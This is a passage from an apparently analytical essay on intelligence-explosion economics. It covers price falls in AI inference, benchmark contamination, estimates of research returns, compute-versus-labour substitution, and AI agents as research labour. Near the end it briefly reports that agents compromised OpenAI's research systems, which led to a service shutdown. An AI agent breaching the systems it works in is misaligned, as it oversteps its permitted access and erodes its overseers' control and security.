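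Reaching a fixed score gets cheaper over time, but reaching the best available score gets more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the record-holding model on their benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because newer models are larger and reason for longer. Holding cost constant roughly halves the rate at which good-value models improved on GPQA, a science test, so much of the progress there came from using more compute on each question. On AIME, a math test, it reduces the rate by only about a sixth.

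### Models tuned to the benchmark

The price of a given benchmark score can also fall because newer, cheaper models have been trained more on questions like those in the benchmark. Suppose a 2025 model scores 75% for 30 cents a question and a 2026 model scores 75% for 0.3 cents. On new questions of the same difficulty, the 2025 model still scores 75%, but the 2026 model scores 65%, a score that would have cost 3 cents a question in 2025. The price of the benchmark score fell 100-fold, but the price of the ability it is supposed to measure fell only 10-fold.

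a16z warned about this in its 2024 estimate, since developers can train on benchmark questions, by accident or on purpose. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, measured how much it could matter. The study combines scores on 64 benchmarks into one scale of capability, then estimates how the price per token of a model with constant capability changed from January 2025 to July 2026. It fell about 40% a year, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%.

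A 40% fall is a 1.7-fold drop, far short of 13-fold. Zhu's index covers all the models on sale, not just the cheapest at each score, and it measures the price per token instead of per completed answer. When Zhu tried to measure the price per completed task, the data were too limited to show whether it had fallen. The data included only 14 of the 87 models on which Epoch AI's estimate depends, too few to test that estimate.

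The average list price in Zhu's data rose 7% a year, so the fall in the adjusted price comes entirely from the rise in measured capability. If benchmarks overstate that rise, they also overstate the fall in the adjusted price. Zhu could test nine of the ten benchmarks that link older and newer models on the scale, and in six found signs that the benchmark was unusually easy or hard for models from particular years. Such signs would be expected if test questions had leaked into training data, but they do not prove that this happened.

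Removing the six benchmarks barely changed the ranking of models but slowed the estimated fall in price. The table shows the results for three ways of handling errors in measured capability.

| Treatment of measurement error | Yearly fall, all benchmarks | Yearly fall, without the six |
|---|---|---|
| Main method | 40% | 29% |
| Correction for random error | 53% | 30% |
| No correction | 59% | 32% |

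Two of the three estimates in the last column are not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Epoch AI's results would fit this explanation, since prices fell fastest in mathematics, where developers have trained models on huge numbers of practice problems. But practice can also make a model better at mathematics in general. Distinguishing the two effects requires testing models on new questions that no developer has seen.

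### Older models priced above cost

Companies rarely cut the price of a model after launch. Gundlach and colleagues found only one price change among the closed models in their data. In Zhu's data, the prices of existing models fell about 7% a year, and nearly all of the fall in the adjusted price happened when new models came out. Half of that fall came in February and September 2025.

The cost of running an old model keeps falling as chips and serving software improve. Suppose a model costs $5 per million tokens to run at launch and sells for $10. Two years later it costs $2 to run but still sells for $10. Then a new model with the same ability appears that costs $1 to run and sells for $1.25.

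The price has fallen 8-fold in a day, but only a factor of 2 comes from the new model's lower running cost. The other factor of 4 comes from the markup falling from 5 to 1.25. The old model's markup had grown from 2 to 5 because its running costs fell while its price did not. Attributing the 8-fold fall to the new model's design would therefore credit its developers with two years of improvements in chips and software and with the effect of competition.

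A similar effect may explain why prices fall fastest for newly reached scores. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can charge a premium for being first, until competitors catch up. They estimate that the price of a score first reached two years earlier falls 4.7-fold a year. This is close to the 4.6-fold fall for open-weight models on GPQA, as one would expect if both prices include little of this premium. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest GPQA scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest. They think technical changes may also contribute, such as more use of mixture-of-experts designs in capable models.

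Old models can also become more expensive. Low-priced sellers sometimes stop offering an old open-weight model, leaving only the expensive sellers. Gundlach and colleagues leave out such price rises, which is sensible for measuring technology but makes the measured fall in prices slightly faster.

Prices can also fall below cost. Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, pointed out that investors have covered large losses at AI companies, so some of the price drop may be a subsidy to users. If a company goes from charging twice its cost to charging half its cost, its price falls fourfold with no change in technology.

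### The effect on estimates of r

The choice of figure matters for forecasts of automated AI research. Karthik Tadepalli's model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates how many AI researchers a laboratory can run on a fixed stock of chips, so only the algorithmic part of the price fall is relevant. Cheaper chips don't raise that number if the laboratory buys no more of them, and neither does a lower markup, since a laboratory doesn't charge itself one.

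Tadepalli estimates that staff at the leading AI laboratories grew about 2.4-fold a year. The returns to research effort, r, are the logarithm of the yearly efficiency gain in running models (not in training them) divided by the logarithm of 2.4. Counting the whole 13-fold price fall as an efficiency gain would give an r of about 3. Counting only the 3.2-fold algorithmic gain gives an r of about 1.4, with a 90% interval from 0.5 to 2.2. That interval includes values below and above 1, the threshold for research that speeds itself up.

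Because the 3.2-fold figure comes from few models over a short period, Tadepalli averages it with three estimates based on training, giving it half the weight. One of the three comes from the reconstruction of old language models, where the gain that did not depend on scale was 2.6-fold in total, or only about 9% a year. The average is 2.5-fold a year, which lowers r to 1.07. In Tadepalli's simulations, AI progress speeds itself up in 49% of cases, and knowing the exact rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether it does.

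## AI laboratories: researchers and experiment compute

Karthik Tadepalli's estimate of r divides the growth of software efficiency by the growth of staff at the leading AI laboratories. Over the same years, the laboratories bought far more computing power and used much of it for experiments. If those experiments produced some of the progress, the estimate attributes to researchers some gains that were due to the added computing power.

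### Why AI research needs so much compute

AI researchers usually can't predict from theory alone whether a change will improve a model, so they train one small model with the change and another without it. If the change helps, they repeat the test on larger models.

The compute for these tests, called experiment compute, is separate from the compute used for final training runs and for serving users. It is research capital, like the donated computers that test changes to Stockfish.

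Headcount and experiment compute grew together partly because investors gave the laboratories more money, which they spent on both. Chips also became cheaper relative to researchers' pay. Larger models required larger experiments too, because a result from a tiny model may not hold in one a thousand times its size. The record therefore contains few years in which only one input grew.

### A worked example with invented numbers

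Suppose software efficiency grows 3-fold a year (1.1 in natural logarithms), headcount about 1.5-fold (0.4), and experiment compute about 3.3-fold (1.2). Suppose also that compute's weight in research, γ, is 0.5 and that σ is 1. These are round numbers for illustration, not estimates.

Counting only researchers gives r = 1.1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.75. If experiment compute is counted too, research effort grows 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.8 a year, so r is about 1.4. But if a laboratory adds researchers without adding chips, the return is only labour's part, (1 − γ) × r, or about 0.7.

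The difference matters once AI systems can do a researcher's whole job. With a fixed number of chips to run them, doubling software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers. If the return to researchers alone is 0.7, that doubling eventually leads to another 0.7 doublings of efficiency, then about 0.5, then about 0.3. These further gains add up to a little over two doublings, and progress fades. If the return is 2.75, each round is larger than the one before, and progress keeps speeding up. The threshold between the two outcomes is a return of 1, so counting experiment compute reverses the forecast.

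The next table keeps the same growth rates and changes γ.

| Compute's weight γ | r, counting both inputs | Return to researchers alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| 0.2 | 1.96 | 1.57 |
| 0.37 | 1.58 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.38 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 1.15 | 0.34 |

If σ is 1 and a laboratory buys the cheapest mix of inputs, γ is compute's share of the research budget. The news outlet The Information reported that OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. Those figures give a γ of 0.59 and, with the invented growth rates, a return to researchers alone of about 0.5. But much of the pay at AI companies comes as shares. If salaries were 40% of total pay, γ would fall to 0.36 and the return would rise to about 1, the dividing line.

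Budget shares are an unreliable guide to γ. Laboratories can't hire good researchers as fast as they would like, and they may get discounts on chips. If a laboratory would gain more from another researcher than from spending the same money on chips, but can't find the researcher, its γ is below compute's share of its budget.

### Whitfill and Wu's model

The example also assumes that σ is 1. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ for AI research. They wanted to know whether AI that does AI research could set off a software-only intelligence explosion, in which software improves faster and faster while the number of chips stays the same.

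Their model is the Jones law with two inputs:

dA/dt = θ A^(1−β) F(K, L)^λ

Here A is software efficiency, K is experiment compute, L is research labour and F combines the two with an elasticity of substitution σ. Once an AI can replace a human researcher, labour becomes

L = human researchers + (A × compute for running AI researchers) ÷ (compute that one AI researcher needs)

so better software adds researchers without adding chips. The condition for an explosion depends on σ:

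| σ | Condition for an explosion with fixed chips |
|---|---|
| above 1 | r > 1 |
| exactly 1 | (1 − γ) × r > 1 |
| below 1 | β < 0 |

When σ is above 1, extra researchers can make up for missing chips. With γ at 0.5 and σ at 2, research effort eventually rises in proportion to the number of researchers, so γ drops out of the condition. When σ is below 1, the supply of chips caps research effort, however many AI researchers there are. Progress could then speed up only if β were negative, meaning that ideas got easier to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then have set off an explosion.

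To estimate σ, they assume that each laboratory buys the cheapest mix of people and compute. Then

log(research compute per employee) = constant + σ × log(wage ÷ price of compute)

The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each for one laboratory in one year. Headcounts come from PitchBook, a business database, and include staff who do no research. Whitfill and Wu took wages from financial statements where they could, and otherwise from job advertisements and salary websites. For the price of compute, they used rental rates for the chips that each laboratory probably had.

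The estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers (σ) is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.66 after allowing for errors in the data, so the two look like strong substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu then tried a version in which the useful input is the number of experiments near the size of the laboratory's largest models. A laboratory with a bigger model needs more compute for each such experiment, so they divided research compute by training compute, which adds training compute as a variable in the equation. The estimate of σ became −0.10, with a standard error of 0.42. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers achieves nothing unless the number of large experiments also increases.

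### Why training compute reverses the result

Another invented example shows how the same purchases can produce both answers.

| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Wage | 1 | 1 |
| Price of a unit of compute | 1 | 0.5 |
| Research compute per employee | 1 | 6 |
| Compute for the largest model | 1 | 6 |
| Price of an experiment as large as that model | 1 | 3 |
| Such experiments per employee | 1 | 1 |

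The price of compute halved, and the laboratory bought six times as much per employee. Since 2^2.58 is 6, the elasticity of substitution between compute and employees (σ) is 2.58. But the largest model also needs six times as much compute as before, so an experiment of that size costs 0.5 × 6 = 3 times as much. The laboratory still runs as many of these experiments per employee. If it could easily have replaced them with people, it would have run fewer when their price tripled, so σ is zero when compute is measured in experiments of that size.

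Whitfill and Wu point out that if raw compute were the right input, adding training compute to the equation should not have changed the estimate. This favors the version with large experiments, but not decisively, because adding a variable can also make a wrong equation worse.

That version also has a serious problem, because Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute. They assumed it was one third of training compute for every laboratory in every year, because The Information had reported that ratio for OpenAI in 2024. This implies that every laboratory always has enough research compute for the same number of large experiments. Training compute also appears on both sides of the equation, so headcount is the only part of the left-hand side that training compute doesn't determine. The estimate of −0.10 therefore means that laboratories with the same training compute had about the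 same headcount whatever the relative price of compute. The assumption comes close to building in a σ near zero, and Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong".

### Testing the one-third assumption

The assumption fits OpenAI's 2024 spending poorly. Whitfill and Wu's method implies that OpenAI used about 1.3 × 10^25 operations for research in 2023 and 2024, which would have cost roughly $30 million. OpenAI reportedly spent about $1 billion on research compute in 2024, more than 30 times as much.

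The constant in the equation would absorb an error of the same size in every year, so the error matters only if it changed over time. The direction of any change is unclear. OpenAI's reported $3 billion of training compute in 2024 would have paid for about 50 models the size of GPT-4, far more than it released, so much of that compute probably went to experiments. If final training runs had cost $0.5 billion, a figure made up for illustration, OpenAI would have spent seven times as much on experiments as on final runs, rather than a third as much. But Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, suspects that OpenAI's largest run in 2015 used well under a tenth of the company's compute and that the share has grown since. If so, the ratio of experiments to final runs might have been even higher in the early years.

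Whitfill and Wu also repeated their estimates with other data and methods. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Data or method | σ with raw compute | σ with large experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.66) | −0.10 (0.42) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.63) | −0.77 (0.57) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.42) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.81) | −0.01 (0.42) |
| Another way of calculating compute prices | 0.89 (0.12) | −0.13 (0.16) |
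| Local wages in place of the laboratory's own | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

The last row addresses the possibility that better research methods raised both pay and compute use. Wages for skilled workers in the same area affect what a laboratory has to pay but are unlikely to depend on its methods.

With a different price series, the raw-compute estimate falls from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the dividing line of 1, although Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar in every test. The estimate from 2020 onwards is above 1 by less than its standard error. The evidence that researchers can replace compute therefore depends on the price series, and it is much weaker for recent years. The estimates of σ in the other column are all near or below zero, but they all use the one-third assumption.

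### How tightly compute limits progress

Some people expect compute to cap progress because machine learning is experimental. In their view, AI researchers could write better code and choose better experiments, but they would eventually get as much as possible from their chips. Ideas would keep getting harder to find, so each one would take more experiments, and progress would slow.

Epoch AI made this argument numerically. It cites an estimate that σ between labour and capital in American manufacturing plants is 0.7, and concludes that at such a value a software-only explosion would stop before efficiency improved tenfold. The table shows how much faster research would go with more labour and the same compute, if γ is 0.5 and λ is 1.

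| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 30 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |

Davidson thinks compute would be only a weak constraint at first. Economists' estimates of σ run from about 0.45 to 0.87, but they come from industries where the ratio of labour to capital changed modestly. Automated research could multiply labour by many thousands, so those estimates are a poor guide. For AI research, Davidson expects a σ between 0.83 and 1, and argues that values in this range give similar forecasts until labour has grown about 100,000-fold.

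The table supports Davidson only for the early stages. With ten times the labour, research at a σ of 0.83 goes nearly as fast as at a σ of 1, but with 1,000 times the labour it goes only a third as fast. Davidson allows for a later limit and gives a 10% to 40% chance of a very large explosion, which he defines as at least a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute within a year with no new hardware.

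The history of the field is also evidence against a low σ. Between 2012 and 2025, compute for AI experiments grew by a factor of roughly 100 million, while the number of frontier researchers grew by a factor of perhaps 1,000 to 10,000. If the two were poor substitutes, researchers would long ago have become the bottleneck, and more chips would have added almost nothing. Laboratories would also have spent a shrinking share of their budgets on chips as chips got cheaper, but that share has grown.

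This argument works against raw compute as the input, but not against large experiments. A company that spends half as much on tests as on its model can run 500 tests, each a thousandth of the model's size, whether the model costs $1 million or $100 million. Its compute grows 100-fold while its supply of useful experiments stays the same. But researchers who think large experiments limit progress have to accept an odd coincidence. If a laboratory's staff thought ten times more slowly, research would surely slow down a great deal, yet on this view speeding them up tenfold would make hardly any difference.

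### Whether better software makes experiments cheaper

Whitfill and Wu's model fixes the amount of experiment compute when chips are fixed. But software that trains a model with half the compute also lets a laboratory run twice as many experiments on the same chips. Better software would then raise both inputs:

dA/dt = θ A^(1−β) F(A × K, A × L)^λ

If both inputs double, F doubles whatever σ is. A therefore factors out of F, and the growth rate of software becomes θ A^(λ−β) F(K, L)^λ. This rate rises with A if λ > β, which is the same as r > 1. Even if researchers and compute were perfect complements, the condition would still be r > 1, rather than β < 0 or (1 − γ) × r > 1. In the worked example, the figure to compare with 1 would be 1.4 instead of 0.7, and the forecast would reverse again.

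This reply assumes that software improvements help experiments as much as they help AI researchers. Experiments mostly involve training models, while AI researchers use compute to run a finished one, and efficiency may improve at different rates for training and running models. If σ is below 1, the slower of the two will limit research progress.

The reply also fails if experiments have to keep up with the largest model. Whitfill and Wu note that better software increases effective training compute and effective research compute by the same factor, so the number of large experiments a laboratory can run doesn't change. A laboratory could avoid this by no longer building more capable models and instead looking for ways to train an equally capable one with less and less compute. Its experiments would then need less compute, and it could later use what it had learned to train a much bigger model.

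Accepting the reply also changes the raw-compute estimate of σ, because compute has been getting cheaper faster than chip prices show. The equation then needs an extra term:

log(compute per employee) = constant + σ × log(wage ÷ price of compute) + (σ − 1) × log A

Suppose that software efficiency rose 3% whenever wages rose 1% relative to compute prices. The measured slope of 2.58 would then equal σ + 3 × (σ − 1), so the true σ would be 1.4, and the inputs would be much weaker substitutes than the slope suggests. They would still be substitutes, because any positive figure in place of 3% also gives a σ above 1.

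### A forecast without experiment compute

Tadepalli's model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* covers only the labour side of this dispute. In it, compute means the chips that run AI researchers, and Tadepalli states that experiment compute "appears nowhere in the model".

Unlike the usual models, Tadepalli's model distinguishes how many AI researchers a laboratory can run from how much of the work they can do. In those models, enough first-year computer science students could replace a leading researcher. Tadepalli treats research as a set of tasks, some of which only people can do for now. An explosion then requires AI to become cheaper to run fast enough and to take over the remaining tasks fast enough.

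Tadepalli measures task automation with METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software. Using the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. The resulting return is 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22. The return on running costs (r = 1.07) is the lower of the two in 80% of simulations, so Tadepalli identifies running costs as the likely bottleneck.

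Both returns are calculated by dividing by the growth of headcount, which is 0.86 a year in logarithms. If experiment compute grew 4.2-fold a year (about 1.4 in logarithms), the rate for the largest training runs, then research effort grew about 1.15 a year in logarithms with γ at 0.5. The table applies this to Tadepalli's estimate for running costs, with a rough calculation of how often the estimate would exceed 1 in the simulations.

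| Inputs counted | Return | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers only | 1.07 | 56% |
| Researchers and compute, if better software also makes experiments cheaper | 0.80 | about 31% |
| Researchers and compute, if it doesn't | 0.40 | about 2% |

A γ of 0.3 would raise the last figure to about 14%. On these numbers, the forecast depends about as much on the role of experiment compute as on the rate of efficiency progress.

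### AI agents as research labour

Since 2026, researchers and compute have become harder to separate as inputs, because AI agents now write code, fix errors and monitor training runs. The chips that run these agents provide research labour, and the laboratory could have used the same chips for experiments.

Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers and 400 units of compute, and research effort is the square root of the product of labour and experiment compute. At first, one unit of compute can run an agent that does one researcher's work.

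| | Compute for agents | Compute for experiments | Total labour | Research effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0 | 400 | 100 | 200 |
| Agents, best division | 150 | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Agents twice as efficient, best division | 175 | 225 | 450 | 318 |

Headcount and total compute are the same in every row, yet research effort rises 59% because the agents that earlier work produced add labour. A study that counted only researchers and chips would wrongly conclude that researchers had become much more productive or that ideas had become easier to find.

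OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that by mid-August the company's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by its research staff, up from less than one before June. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), put the median at $2,400 a day. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that some researchers used as much as $23,000 a day.

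Different methods of converting these figures into researchers give very different answers. At $2,400 a day and 250 working days, the median researcher's agents cost $600,000 a year. If a researcher also costs $600,000, the method that Bloom and colleagues use would count a researcher with agents as two researchers. Adding up working time instead gives 4.1 as of August. OpenAI's own cost is lower than the list price, which includes a markup.

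Neither count adjusts for the quality of the work. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models. In September, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny part of the agents' work.

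OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks. It also says that compute limits progress and may become a more important limit. Some evidence suggests that compute is already limiting experiments. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous reader's comments on the November charts, notes that since July researchers' use of AI had grown about tenfold and lines of code per person about eightfold, while experiments per researcher had almost levelled off.

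This is the expected result if agents supply plenty of labour but chips for experiments are scarce. But researchers may also be running larger or better-chosen experiments, in which case the number would not reflect the improvement. The amount of code is an even worse measure of research, since agents can write a lot of code that achieves little. The earlier figures are no clearer, because experiments per person reached a record in August, but OpenAI points out that its available compute had also grown a lot.

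### Experiments that would separate the inputs

Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to measure σ. A laboratory could give some teams more experiment compute, give others more staff or a larger allowance for agents, and leave the rest unchanged. It would choose the teams at random, because managers otherwise give the most chips to projects that already look promising. After some months, a separate group could test each team's ideas on models of several sizes and measure how much training compute they saved.

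The effect of extra compute depends heavily on how much is added. The table shows how much more research a team would produce with extra compute and the same staff, if γ is 0.5 and λ is 1.

| Compute per team | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as much | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10 times as much | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times as much | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |

Doubling a team's compute would give a fair estimate of γ but not of σ, because the three values of σ predict almost the same output and one lucky idea would easily hide the difference. Measuring σ takes changes in compute of tenfold or more. A laboratory could make some of them by cutting compute budgets, which costs less than raising them. With a tenth of the compute, output would fall to 18% of its former level if σ is 0.5 and to 43% if σ is 2.

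Multiplying agents instead of chips would test the explosion scenario more directly. If teams with a hundred times as many agents and the same experiment compute found little more than the other teams, compute would be the bottleneck. The test might underestimate the gains from adding future AI researchers, who may choose experiments better than today's agents do.

Teams in one company also read each other's results, so a discovery by a team with many chips would soon help the teams with few and make the difference between them look smaller than it is. A short trial can't replace the historical estimates of r, because it can't show how fast ideas get harder to find, but it could supply the γ needed to work out how much of r is due to researchers.

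Studying accidental changes in compute takes fewer resources than running trials. If chips arrive late, a laboratory has the same staff but less compute than it planned, for reasons unrelated to how well its research is going. OpenAI's security restrictions last summer are harder to interpret. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research systems, OpenAI shut down a service that its training runs depended on. The compute in use for reinforcement learning fell sharply while the staff stayed the same, but researchers also had to rebuild their ways of working, so any fall in output would reflect both the lost compute and the lost time.

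On August 7, OpenAI began restricting work on one class of model, Astra, and that class's chip use fell 59% in a week. Use by other classes rose 17%, offsetting about 85% of the fall, so total compute hardly changed. This episode could show what happens when researchers have to switch models, but not when they have fewer chips.
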